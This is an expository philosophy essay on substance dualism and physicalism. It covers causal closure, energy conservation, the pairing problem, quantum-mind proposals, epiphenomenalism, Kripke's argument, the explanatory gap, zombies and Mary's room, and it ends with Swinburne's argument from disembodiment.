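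Descartes replied that people already found it easy to think of one thing moving another without pushing it. They thought of a rock's weight as a separate quality that carried the rock downwards without pressing on it. Descartes considered this theory of weight false. He thought people had taken the idea from their experience of the soul moving the body and misapplied it to rocks.

Elisabeth answered that a mistaken theory about rocks was no reason to believe that an immaterial thing can move a body. She found it easier to accept that the soul has matter and takes up space. She also found it hard to understand why a soul that could exist without the body should lose its power to reason because of a "vaporous condition" in the body. This objection resembles the modern argument from brain damage. Descartes then advised her to rely on ordinary life, which teaches everyone that soul and body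 are united. She replied that her senses showed her that the soul moves the body, but not how. Nobody has found an answer from Descartes to that letter.

Elisabeth's argument assumes that things can move each other only by contact. Newton abandoned that assumption in 1687, when he described the sun and the earth pulling on each other across empty space. Physicists can't say why masses attract, because every explanation stops at some basic law. A dualist can therefore say it is a basic fact that souls move brains. But Newton's law gives the strength of the pull at any distance, and dualists have not produced a comparable law for souls. Later critics have also found objections that don't depend on contact.

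### Does every physical event have a physical cause?

The cook's arm moves because cells in her motor cortex fire, triggering impulses that travel from her spinal cord to her muscles. According to the principle of causal closure, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so a chain like this never has to include a nonphysical cause. David Lewis relied on this principle in arguing that experiences are brain states.

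Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, points out that closure doesn't rule out souls, which might exist without ever affecting anything physical. Closure alone doesn't show that a soul never moves an arm either, since the movement might have two causes. So Kim adds a principle of exclusion. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else happening at the same time also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination. An example of overdetermination is two bullets striking a man's heart at the same instant, when either would have killed him.

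1. The firing of the cook's motor cells has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Her soul's decision, if she has a soul, is not that physical cause.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined.
4. Voluntary movements are not always overdetermined.

It follows that her soul's decision did not make the cells fire.

Premise 2 follows from what "soul" means. Premise 3 is hard to deny, because if the physical cause was enough, the soul had nothing left to contribute. A few philosophers reject premise 4 and accept that our movements always have two independent causes. David Papineau objects in *Naturalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) that there are no other examples in nature of effects that always have two such causes. Rejecting premise 4 would do little to help a believer in the soul anyway, since the cook's hand would have gone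 to the tap even if her soul had decided nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1.

Kim uses similar reasoning against property dualists, and against physicalists who think that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them. Suppose a pain causes a wish for cold water. If the wish depends wholly on a brain state, the pain can cause the wish only by causing that brain state. But the pain also depends wholly on a brain state, which is enough to cause the one the wish depends on, so the pain itself seems to do nothing. Kim compares the pain and the wish to two successive shadows of a moving car, neither of which causes the other.

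Identity theorists avoid this problem, because they think the pain is the first brain state and so causes whatever that state causes. Many other physicalists reply that the pain and the brain state are not two independent causes, since being in that brain state is all it takes to be in pain. Dualists can't give that reply, because they think the brain state could in principle occur without the pain.

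### The evidence for closure

Some critics think physicalists accept closure out of loyalty to science rather than because of evidence. Papineau answers with a short history of what physicists have accepted as causes.

| Period | What could cause a physical event | Could a non-physical mind move the body? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 17th century | Only particles hitting other particles | No |
| After Newton | Forces of any kind, including mental ones | Yes |
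| From the mid-19th century, after physicists accepted the conservation of energy | Any force that obeys strict laws | Yes, but not spontaneously |
| From the mid-20th century | Only the basic forces that also act outside living bodies | No |

On this account, scientists moved towards closure, away from it, and back again as the evidence changed. The last change came from detailed work on nerve cells. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured how sodium and potassium cross the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. From these measurements they calculated that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres a second, and they recorded a speed of 21.2. Philosophers began publishing modern arguments for physicalism in the same decade, which suggests that they were responding to the science. The blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* praises an earlier version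 of this history but notes that it is quick and sometimes speculative.

The encyclopedia article *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* stresses that closure, if true, is an empirical finding. A dualist can object that the evidence comes from the wrong places, such as the nerves of squid. Descartes thought that animals were machines, so he would have expected those nerves to obey ordinary physics. There is much less evidence from humans, and nobody has traced every event in the brain of a person making a decision. The philosopher Alin Cucu thinks that studies of voluntary action probably show a gap in the chain of physical causes, which an immaterial mind might fill.

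However, failing to trace a physical cause is different from finding that there isn't one. Nobody has traced the path of every raindrop in a storm, but that is no reason to think a non-physical force moves some of them. Human nerve cells also use the same kind of electrical signalling as a squid's, so a soul that made them fire would have to interfere with processes that physiologists understand well, and they have never found such interference. This is good inductive evidence for closure, though a dualist with strong independent reasons to believe in a soul may think those reasons outweigh it.

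Dualists can also ask how the closure principle should be stated. In *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, E.J. Lowe compares several versions and argues that some forms of interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind and the body affect each other, are compatible with the strongest plausible ones. Suppose one brain event causes an event in the soul, which then causes a second brain event. The first brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the second, yet the second would not have happened without the soul. Kim's version rules this out because it requires a physical cause at the same time as any other cause, so a physicalist needs evidence for that stricter principle. But a soul of this kind does little to support belief in free choice, because the earlier brain event determines what it decides.

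### Would a soul break the law of conservation of energy?

In the 1690s Leibniz objected that a soul acting on matter would violate the laws of motion. He took Descartes to believe that a soul could change the direction of moving matter without changing the total amount of motion. In modern physics, however, the total momentum of a set of bodies stays the same, and momentum depends on direction as well as mass and speed, so a soul that turned a particle aside would change the total.

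Modern philosophers usually state the objection in terms of energy. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that many people regard it as "the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism".

1. If a soul acted on a brain, the brain's energy would change by more or less than the energy flowing in and out.
2. Energy never changes in that way, in brains or anywhere else.
3. So no soul acts on a brain.

Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that the second premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. He bases this on a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. Roughly, energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places.

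If gravity were half as strong on Tuesdays, lifting a 10-kilogram weight by one metre would take about 49 joules that day, and dropping it on Wednesday would release about 98, so anyone could gain about 49 joules a week from nothing. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics don't change over time in this way.

Noether also proved the converse, that if energy is conserved, the laws don't vary with time. The cook's soul would act on her brain when she made a decision, but not a century earlier or on Mars. Events in her brain would then depend on time and place in a way that the ordinary laws don't, so energy and momentum would not be conserved there. Pitts therefore accepts the first premise. But the theorem guarantees conservation only where nothing from outside physics interferes, and the dispute is about whether anything does.

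Many dualists have tried to show that a soul could act without changing the amount of energy. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, argue that these attempts fail. One suggestion is that the soul moves energy from one place to another while keeping the total the same. But in modern physics energy is conserved at every point, not only in the universe as a whole, so it can't vanish in one place and appear in another without travelling between them.

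Lowe once suggested that the soul might slightly alter a physical constant, such as the charge on the electron. To test this, Cucu and Pitts use a simple model in which a field has a strength *φ* at each point and *k* stands for the constant. If *ρ* is the energy at a point and *J* is the flow of energy, then:

∂*ρ*/∂*t* + ∂*J*/∂*x* = ½*φ*² · ∂*k*/∂*t*

The left side is the rate at which energy builds up at a point plus the net rate at which it flows away. Conservation requires this sum to be zero. Where the field isn't zero, the sum is zero only while *k* stays constant, so a soul that changed *k* there would create or destroy energy.

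Another suggestion is that the soul has mental energy, which it exchanges for physical energy. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief or desire would balance the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres a second. This question cannot be answered without a mathematical theory of the mind.

They conclude that a dualist should accept that energy conservation fails where a soul acts. Conservation would still hold in refrigerators, stars and everything else that souls don't act on, so physics, chemistry, biology and economics would not collapse, contrary to what the philosopher Mario Bunge feared. Engineers often study systems that an outside force drives, such as a swing that a parent pushes. The comparison is imperfect, since the parent loses the energy that the swing gains and a soul has none to lose.

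A physicalist can still ask why brains should be an exception to a law that has held in every system physicists have tested. Pitts answers that dualists have independent arguments for thinking brains are different, and that most of the tests did not involve brains. His answer depends on the strength of those arguments, but it means that nobody can refute dualism with school physics alone.

To support the objection with evidence, researchers would have to study brains, because measurements of the whole body are too coarse. Around 1900 the chemist Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy from their food to well within 1%. But an adult uses about 10 million joules a day, so 1% is 100,000 joules. Opening an ion channel, a gate that lets charged atoms into a nerve cell, takes very roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A soul could open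 a million of them with 10⁻¹³ joules, far too little for Atwater to have noticed.

A better test would be to record someone's neurons during a decision and show that known currents account for every change in the cells' voltage. Cucu and Pitts point out that energy conservation would then no longer matter to the argument, because the researchers could cite the physical causes they had found for everything the cells did.

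General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, may make dualism harder to defend. Some have hoped that it would help dualists, because physicists disagree about whether energy is really conserved in it, but Pitts argues the opposite in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019). He has calculated that, in the simplest case, any non-physical influence would have to be the same everywhere and at all times. A human soul's influence could meet that condition only if it were zero. This objection doesn't assume that energy is conserved in brains, but Pitts says that the simplest case may not be representative.

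### Why does a soul move only its own body?

Kim raised another objection in *Lonely Souls* (2001). Suppose two guns go off at the same moment and two people die. We can find out which gun killed which person by following the bullets, because each gun stands in a different spatial relation to each victim. Now suppose Ann's soul and Ben's soul both decide at the same moment to raise a left arm, and both people's arms go up. A dualist has to explain why Ann's decision raised Ann's arm and not Ben's.

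If souls are not in space, Ann's soul is no nearer to her arm than to Ben's, so distance can't explain why it moves her arm and not his. Biola University's *Why Does My Soul Act on My Particular Body* explains that we can't answer that the arm belongs to Ann, because what makes it her arm is that her soul can move it. Philosophers call this the pairing problem. Brenner (2024), in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, considers it the best way to state the objection that souls can't interact with bodies.

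A dualist can reply that each soul has a direct power to move one particular body, and that this needs no further explanation. This reply rejects Kim's assumption that something else must always connect a cause to its effect. McKay argues in *Problems with the "Problems" with Psychophysical Causation* that dualists can answer the pairing problem as well as the objections from closure and from the mystery of interaction.

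A dualist can also appeal to basic laws that link souls with bodies. But a law that links Ann's soul with Ann's body mentions particular individuals, unlike the basic laws of physics, which apply to every electron alike. A dualist would also need one such law for each person, more than eight billion in all. A general law would be simpler, for example that any soul acts on the brain that produced it. This suits Hasker's emergent dualism, because a brain that produces its own soul doesn't need to be matched with one that already exists.

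Some dualists agree with Elisabeth that souls might be in space. Ann's soul could then act on her arm because the soul is where she is. This solves the immediate problem, but a soul with a location is harder to distinguish from an unknown kind of physical thing, and nobody has detected such a soul.

Thomists can deny that there are two separate things to pair, since they think the soul is the form of one particular body. Hyde (2023), in *Kim and the Pairing Problem for Dualism*, defends a Thomist reply based on agent causation, the idea that a person's actions are caused by the person herself and not merely by events inside her. The Thomist view explains why Ann's soul goes with Ann's body while she is alive. It is less clear what would tie her soul to that body after death, when the body no longer exists.

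Kim's objection shows that dualists must either accept as basic that Ann's decision moves her arm and not Ben's, or explain this with further assumptions, though it doesn't show that souls are impossible. Physicalists can explain it because, if Ann's decision is an event in her brain, her nerves connect it to her arm and not to his.

### Could a soul work through quantum chance?

Quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, usually predicts only the chances of different outcomes. Some dualists think this leaves room for the soul. The best-known proposal came in 1992 from the physicist Friedrich Beck and John Eccles, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, the first cell may or may not release a packet of chemicals that affects the second. Beck and Eccles suggested that a quantum event triggers the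 release, and that the mind makes release more likely at many synapses at once. They thought quantum uncertainty would let the mind do this without using energy.

In popular accounts, the soul sometimes "borrows" a little energy and pays it back before anything in physics forbids it. This relies on the relation between uncertainty in energy, Δ*E*, and a length of time, Δ*t*. Physicists don't all accept that the relation permits borrowing, but suppose that it does. Changes in a nerve cell typically take about a millisecond. Over that time the soul could borrow about

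Δ*E* ≈ *ħ*/(2Δ*t*) = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/(2 × 0.001) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³² joules

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The molecules in the brain are constantly jostling because they are warm. The typical energy of this motion is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, which at body temperature (310 kelvin) is

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 310 ≈ 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules

This is about eighty billion times the amount the soul could borrow, so the molecules would hit one another far harder than the soul could push them. The two energies would be equal only if the soul borrowed the energy for about a hundredth of a trillionth of a second. Beck and Eccles partly avoid this problem by placing the quantum event in a very fast molecular trigger, but nobody has provided the evidence they need that such a trigger controls the release. Heat also causes much of the randomness in nerve cells, and that randomness doesn't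 leave the outcome open in the way the proposal requires.

In a better version, the soul influences which of the possible outcomes occurs, without pushing anything. If a nerve impulse has a 25% chance of causing neurotransmitter release, physics allows either outcome, so no single event would break a law. However, Papineau points out that causal closure has a quantum version, in which earlier physical events fix the chances of what happens next. If the soul makes a difference, it must change those chances, and that should show up in statistics.

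Suppose a soul raises the chance that an impulse triggers release from 25% to 30% while a person is deciding. Over 1,000 impulses, we would expect about 250 releases without the soul, give or take about 14, and about 300 with it. The odds against getting 300 or more by luck are several thousand to one. If the soul raised the chance only to 26%, researchers would need about 25,000 impulses to be equally confident.

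A soul couldn't escape detection just by making its influence very small. Suppose impulses reach a cell through 1,000 synapses at once, and the soul raises the probability of release at each one from 25% to 26%. That adds about ten releases on average, but chance alone makes the number vary by about 14 either way, so the extra releases would often make no difference to whether the cell fired. To control the cell reliably, the soul would need a bigger effect, which would be easier to detect.

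The soul might instead coordinate the synapses. Each could still release its chemicals 25% of the time on average, but many would do so together when the soul wanted the cell to fire. To test this, researchers would have to record many synapses at once and look for coordination that physical connections could not explain. Finding extra releases before people move would not be evidence for a soul, because physicalists also think that these releases help to cause movements. Nobody has yet done this test in a person making a decision, so dualists have no evidence of such coordination, though they can still hope that a future test will find it.

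The American physicist Henry Stapp suggests that a mind can hold a plan of action in place by repeatedly attending to the matching brain state. He draws on some interpretations of quantum mechanics in which a physical system takes on a definite state only when somebody observes it, and the theory doesn't determine what the observer chooses to look at or when. He also relies on the quantum Zeno effect, in which very frequent observation can stop certain systems from changing.

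Many physicists reject the idea that observation requires a mind, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics don't use it. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that contact with their surroundings destroys the delicate quantum states of nerve cells in less than a trillionth of a second. Stapp replies that his proposal doesn't need these states to last. But if he is right, attention should sustain patterns of brain activity for longer than their physical causes can explain, and researchers have not found that it does.

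### Epiphenomenalism

Someone can accept closure and still believe that experience is non-physical if they deny, as epiphenomenalists do, that it affects the body. Leibniz instead supposed that God had arranged for souls and bodies to keep in step, like two clocks, without acting on each other. In both views, physical causes are enough to explain everything the body does.

Epiphenomenalists don't have to explain how a mind changes a nerve cell, where the energy for the change comes from, or which probabilities the mind alters. They still have to explain why a particular brain produces a particular person's experiences, although this is easier if experiences are properties of the brain and not of a separate soul.

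Epiphenomenalism has serious consequences, as Kim stresses. We normally think that people act because of what they want and feel. If no mental state had any effects, a man's decision to return a lost wallet would not cause him to return it, and it would be hard to hold him responsible for returning it or keeping it. Memory and reasoning would also be hard to explain, since remembering a party requires the experience of the party to have left some effect. Many modern epiphenomenalists avoid some of these problems by applying their theory only to the way experiences feel. They can allow that decisions are brain states with ordinary effects, but their theory still implies that a headache's unpleasantness never makes anyone take an aspirin.

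It also follows that the cook would say "That hurts" even if nothing hurt. David Lewis thought this made it absurd to base a theory of non-physical experience on what people say about their experiences. An epiphenomenalist can reply that the cook's words are still good evidence of pain because one brain state causes both, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm it doesn't cause. But we trust barometers because people have seen storms follow when the reading falls. Nobody can check another person's words against her pain, and an epiphenomenalist who checked her own words against her own pain would report the same result even if she felt none.

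William James raised a further difficulty for epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no effects. Burns hurt and food is pleasant to a hungry person, which makes sense if pain helps us avoid harm and pleasure helps us find food. But if epiphenomenalism is true, natural selection could not have favoured the right feelings, and burns might just as well have felt delightful while people still pulled their hands away. An epiphenomenalist has to treat the fact that harmful things tend to hurt and useful things tend to please as a lucky result of the laws that link brains with feelings. Identity theorists can accept James's explanation, because they think pain is a brain process and natural selection can act on it.

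Epiphenomenalism is even less attractive to people who believe in a soul. They usually believe that the soul chooses between right and wrong and is responsible for its choices. An epiphenomenal soul could watch the body but not affect it, so it would be unfair to reward or punish the soul for what the body did.

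## Does conscious experience show that the mind is not physical?

Suppose neuroscientists could record what every atom in the cook's brain does as she burns her hand, and could predict from that record everything she says and does. Many philosophers think the record would still leave out how the burn feels, and some conclude that the feeling is not physical. If they are right, identity theory is false, and further studies of damaged or stimulated brains could not change that, because such studies show only which experiences depend on which brain events.

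### Kripke on heat and pain

Smart thought that pain is a brain process but might not have been, much as Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals but might not have. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, denied that a true identity can work like this. "The inventor of bifocals" would have referred to someone else if someone else had invented them, but "Benjamin Franklin" refers to the same man in any situation we imagine. Kripke called terms like "Benjamin Franklin" "rigid". If two rigid terms refer to the same thing, the identity could not have been false. Chemists had to discover by experiment that water is H₂O, but since it is, there could not have been water that wasn't H₂O.

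If the mind is something bodily, it cannot exist without a body. A physicalist must therefore reject Descartes's claim that the mind could exist without the body, rather than accept it and deny only that this ever happens.

Kripke thought that "heat", "pain" and the corresponding scientific terms are all rigid. Heat is the motion of molecules, yet it seems that it could have been something else. Kripke's explanation was that we recognise heat by a sensation, and some other phenomenon might have given us that sensation. When we try to imagine heat without moving molecules, we imagine something else that feels like heat. He argued that we can't explain away the same appearance for pain.

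1. If pain is C-fibre activity, neither could exist without the other.
2. It seems that C-fibre activity could exist without pain, and pain without C-fibre activity.
3. With heat, we can dismiss a similar appearance, because heat is one thing and the sensation by which we recognise it is another.
4. With pain, we can't dismiss it in that way, because anything that feels like pain is pain.
5. If we can't dismiss the appearance in some other way, we should trust it.

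So, unless there is some other explanation, pain is not C-fibre activity. Kripke illustrated the difference between heat and pain by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only had to set molecules moving. To create pain, it seems, he had to make creatures with active C-fibres and also make them feel that activity as pain, rather than as a tickle, as warmth or as nothing.

Kripke also rejected the view that a brain state counts as a pain because of its typical causes and effects. The same state could have had other effects, so on that view a particular pain could have existed without being a pain, which he found absurd. David Lewis accepted that consequence because he thought "pain" works more like "the inventor of bifocals" than like a name.

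Most identity theorists now agree with Kripke that mind-brain identities are necessary if true, and add that we learn them by observation, as we learned that water is H2O. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, points out that Kripke's account helps identity theorists because it explains how pain can be a brain process even though people in pain may know nothing about brains. He also thinks Kripke's argument begs the question. Someone who holds that pain is necessarily a brain process already denies that one could exist without the other, so simply asserting that it could is no argument against them.

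That is fair, but Kripke did more than assert that pain and brain activity could exist separately. He asked why they seem able to, and he admitted that another answer might exist even if the usual one fails. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument*, a 2022 paper, argues that the contrast with heat fails, partly because there may be unconscious pain. A wounded soldier who notices nothing until the fighting stops might be an example. If he was in pain all along, pain and the feeling of it are different things. But Kripke could restate his argument in terms of the feeling, which is what most people mean by pain.

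Gozzano (2022), in *Blocking Kripke's Argument Against the Type-Identity Theory of Mind*, questions the other half of premise 2. To show that two people could have the same feeling with different brain states, we would need to know what makes their feelings the same, and Gozzano argues that we can't establish this.

### Levine's explanatory gap

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) turned Kripke's argument into a more modest one. Once we know how moving molecules make mercury expand and gases rise, we have nothing left to explain about heat except how it feels. C-fibre activity similarly explains a good deal about pain. A pin excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, and the person pulls away. But none of this explains why the process feels as it does. Scientists can also describe how the eye and brain respond to the light from a ripe apple and from a cucumber, but either description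 seems to fit the experience of red as well as the experience of green. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

Levine did not conclude that physicalism is false. What we can imagine depends on what we understand, and a statement can be necessary even though we can imagine it false. In his view, the explanatory gap makes Kripke's cases easy to imagine, because we can picture two things apart when we can't see why they go together.

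Levine still thought the gap was a serious problem for physicalists. Physicists accept some brute facts, such as the strength of gravity, but it would be odd to find one that concerns only highly organised things like brains. Smart, himself an identity theorist, had made almost the same objection to the laws that dualists need.

The gap also makes it hard to find out which identity is true. Levine imagined aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, whose "D-valves" open when they are injured and who behave just as we do in pain. Pain might be C-fibre activity, in which case the aliens don't feel it. Or it might be the broader state of having active C-fibres or open D-valves. No evidence seems able to settle the question, because we don't know what about C-fibre activity makes it hurt. This is a good reason to doubt that neuroscientists can ever complete a type-identity theory, but it doesn't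 show that the theory is false.

### Could there be zombies?

In philosophy, a zombie is an atom-for-atom copy of a conscious person that behaves exactly as she does but has no experiences. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sees little reason to believe that zombies exist and thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. He asks whether they could have existed under different laws.

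1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of them in this way, they could have existed.
3. If they could have existed, consciousness is not physical.

The conclusion is that consciousness is not physical. Premise 3 follows from what physicalism means. If the physical facts determine all the other facts, anything physically identical to the cook in a physically identical world must have the same pain.

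In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 37% of those who answered the question said zombies were conceivable but not possible, 24% said they were possible, and 16% said they were inconceivable. So the most common way to resist the argument is to reject premise 2.

Those who reject premise 1 say that we only think we can conceive of zombies. Robert Kirk used a version of the zombie argument against physicalism in 1974, but by 1999 he was arguing that zombies are impossible. According to Smart's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk's reason is that a creature with all our behaviour and neural properties would be conscious, and so not a zombie. Daniel Dennett compares belief in zombies to vitalism, the old view that living things need a special non-physical force. A vitalist might have claimed to conceive of something that grew, fed and reproduced but wasn't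 alive, and we would now say that he was confused.

Chalmers replies to the comparison with vitalism that vitalists doubted whether physics could explain growth and reproduction, and gave up their view when it did. They did not think that being alive was something more than such functions. Consciousness seems different because each of us notices something besides our behaviour and abilities. This is a good answer, though it rests on how things seem from the inside. Chalmers concedes that the two sides usually end up disagreeing about an intuition.

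A better reason for suspicion, similar to Lewis's complaint about epiphenomenalism, is that the cook's zombie twin would defend the zombie argument just as sincerely as she does. Her defense is therefore poor evidence that her experiences are non-physical. Chalmers answers that this affects only other people's evidence, and that she knows of her own pain directly.

### Identities that we learn by observation

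Physicalists who reject premise 2 usually compare zombies to water that isn't H₂O. We can conceive of such water, but it is impossible, and the same may be true of zombies.

Chalmers replies, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* and elsewhere, that someone who imagines water that isn't H₂O is describing a possible world where some other clear liquid fills the lakes. Her only mistake is to call that liquid water. If we make a similar mistake about zombies, there should still be a possible world that matches our description, physically like ours but with nothing that feels like experience. Anything that doesn't feel like experience isn't experience, so the creatures in that world would be zombies whatever we called them.

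Chalmers adds that anyone who knew every physical fact could work out that the stuff in the lakes, which boils and quenches thirst, is H₂O, so the identity of water and H₂O needs no further explanation. He says nobody could work out from those facts that C-fibre activity hurts. In his view, physicalists therefore treat the connection between C-fibre activity and pain as a basic law while calling it an identity, which he describes as "more akin to theft than to honest toil".

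Physicalists can reply that it matters whether the link between pain and a brain state is called an identity or a basic law. If pain is a brain state, it causes the cook to cry out, and nobody has to explain how a non-physical feeling could do so. If a basic law merely attaches the pain to the brain state, dualists must say either that the pain has no effects or that it has effects physiologists have not found. This is a reason to want the identity to be true, but physicalists still have to accept a necessary truth that no one could work out from the physical facts, and there are no undisputed examples of such truths elsewhere.

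The argument from conceivability can also be used to support physicalism. In 2007 Keith Frankish described "anti-zombies", physical copies of us that are conscious and have nothing non-physical about them. Richard Brown, who restated a similar argument in 2025, calls them "shombies". If they are possible, our physical make-up is enough for consciousness, so zombies are impossible. Zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, yet many people find both conceivable. So either conceivability is a poor guide to possibility, or people are mistaken in thinking they can conceive of one of the two.

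In *The Inconceivability Argument*, Cutter in effect takes the second option. He says nobody can positively conceive of someone having a vivid experience of pink wholly because colourless, insentient atoms are moving about. He argues that when we can't conceive of something even under ideal conditions, it is probably false. But it is hard to know whether our conditions are ideal. Many people once found it inconceivable that non-living matter could make up a living thing.

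### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument concerns Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact, including everything about how eyes and brains respond to colour. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986) puts the argument as follows in *What Mary Didn't Know*:

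1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. There is still something about other people that she doesn't know, because seeing the tomato teaches her what their experiences are like.

So there are truths about other people that physicalism leaves out. Jackson specified other people because physicalists can agree that Mary learns something new about herself, since her brain has changed and there are new physical facts about it. But other people were already having experiences of red while she was studying them.

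David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary learns no new facts and gains only the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise red, much as someone who learns to swim acquires a skill. Jackson answered that Mary might recall a lecture on whether we can know other people's minds, and begin to wonder whether tomatoes look to others as they look to her. She wouldn't be wondering about her own abilities, which don't change while she wonders. This makes it hard to believe that she has gained only abilities, though Jackson admitted that he had no proof.

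Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism too, because a dualist could lecture Mary on ectoplasm over the same black-and-white television and she would still learn something from seeing the tomato. Jackson replied that such lectures could convey all of physics, but that there is no reason to think they could convey everything a dualist believes in. His reply works, but it also means that a theory of the soul would help Mary no more than a theory of the brain.

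Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that we shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what we need to explain how we came to hold them. Light from the tomato changes Mary's brain, so her new knowledge has purely physical causes, and she has no good reason to think she has learned about anything non-physical. Jackson attributes the intuition that she has to the unusual speed of the senses. We normally have to gather a lot of information to learn complicated facts about how things are related, such as whether a drug slows a disease. Vision gives us such facts at a glance, so we mistake them for some simple further quality.

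This is a strong argument against Jackson's former self, who thought that experiences have no physical effects. It is weaker against someone who believes that a non-physical mind acts on the brain, because they will deny that Mary's knowledge has purely physical causes. Jackson assumes that they are wrong, so this dispute also depends on whether the physical world is causally closed.

### Special concepts of experience

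Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something, but think that she learns an old fact in a new way. A hiker may know a cactus by sight and have read a botanist's description of it without realising that it describes the same plant. Brian Loar suggested in 1990 that we recognise our own experiences much as the hiker recognises the cactus. The hiker relies on how the plant looks, whereas we pick out an experience by how it feels, and how it feels is the experience itself. David Papineau compares our concepts of experience to quotation marks. Just as a quotation contains the words it refers to, a concept of seeing red contains a sample of the experience, so Mary couldn't have had this concept in her room, however well she reasoned.

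If this is right, Mary had a complete account of the brain process and lacked only one way of thinking about it. It would also answer Kripke's question about why pain and C-fibre activity each seem able to occur without the other. The answer would be that we think of them in such different ways that no reasoning could connect them.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, calls the appeal to a special feature of our concepts of experience perhaps the most attractive option for physicalists, but argues that it can't succeed. For any proposed feature, he asks whether a zombie's concepts would have it too.

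1. If zombies could lack the feature, the physical facts don't explain why we have it, and there is a new gap in place of the old one.
2. If zombies must have it, it doesn't explain what we know, because Mary's zombie twin would have the feature and still learn nothing like what Mary learns.

Katalin Balog doubts the second point. She suggests that when a zombie says it is "conscious", the word refers to one of its brain states, and what it says is true. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombie philosophers, one of whom insists that they are both conscious in a sense that goes beyond what they can do. It seems that this philosopher is wrong, though a human who said the same would be right. Murillo-Lara (2023) also disputes this half of the dilemma in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, arguing that Chalmers misidentifies why zombies can't share our situation.

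Physicalists can settle for less than Chalmers demands. If brains form concepts of their own states that nobody could derive from a description of those states, then purely physical creatures would find consciousness mysterious, devise thought experiments like Mary's and argue about zombies. That we do these things is therefore little evidence against physicalism. Chalmers would say that his evidence is experience itself, not what people say about it. But physicalists accept that we have experiences, so he has to show that having them reveals that they are not physical. Kripke's remark that whatever feels like pain is pain doesn't establish this, because we could be sure that we are in pain while knowing very little about what pain is.

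### Dualism without a soul

If any of the arguments is sound, identity theory in its usual form is false, but it doesn't follow that there is a soul. The possibility of zombies would show that the cook's pain is something beyond her physical states, but not that anything other than her brain has the pain. A property dualist can say that her brain has both physical properties, such as weighing about 1.3 kilograms, and non-physical ones, such as being in pain.

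Another response, Russellian monism, is named after Bertrand Russell, who observed in the 1920s that physicists tell us what matter does and not what it is like in itself. An electron's charge, for instance, is its disposition to attract and repel other things. Russellian monists hold that something must underlie these dispositions and that it also makes up our experiences. Feigl's suggestion that our experiences show us what a few brain processes are like in themselves comes close to this view. If Russellian monism is true, a copy of the cook that matched her only in what physicists describe might lack her pain, but a copy that also matched the hidden nature of her atoms would feel it.

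Panpsychism is the version in which this hidden nature is a very simple kind of experience. About 8% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured it. Panpsychism needs no separate souls or basic laws linking brains to feelings, and it lets experience have effects, because experience underlies the forces that move things. But it isn't clear how billions of tiny experiences could add up to the cook's single pain. William James's example of twelve people each thinking of one word is as much a problem for panpsychists as for physicalists. Some Russellian monists say instead that the hidden properties are not experiences but can combine to produce them, though nobody can say what such properties would be like.

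| View | Could an exact physical copy lack experience? | Are experiences brain states? | Is there a separate soul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory after Kripke | No | Yes | No |
| Property dualism | Yes | No | No |
| Russellian monism, including panpsychism | Only if "physical" leaves out the hidden nature of matter | Not as neuroscientists describe them | No |
| Substance dualism | Yes | No | Yes |

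The arguments also cover less of the mind than believers in a soul usually want. Chalmers counts explaining how we sort information, report on it and control behaviour among the "easy problems", which he expects neuroscientists to solve in physical terms. He thinks that having a thought or a regret feels like something, but he does not think that weighing reasons requires anything non-physical. Kim similarly came to think that physicalism is true of beliefs and intentions and fails only for the way experiences feel.

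The modern arguments are most persuasive about pain and colour, which Aquinas assigned partly to the body, and they do not support his claim that the intellect is immaterial.

### Swinburne's argument from disembodiment

A dualist needs a further argument to show that souls exist. Swinburne gave one, an update of Descartes's, in *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986). A simplified version follows.

1. I am conscious today.
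2. Whatever else is true of me today, provided that it is consistent with my being conscious now and with my body's being destroyed tonight, it is possible that I will exist tomorrow.
3. I couldn't exist tomorrow, after the destruction of my body, unless I had a non-physical part today.

So I have a non-physical part today, my soul. The support for premise 2 is that we can tell a coherent story in which someone loses her body and goes on thinking. Premise 3 relies on the idea that nothing can survive losing all its parts at once.

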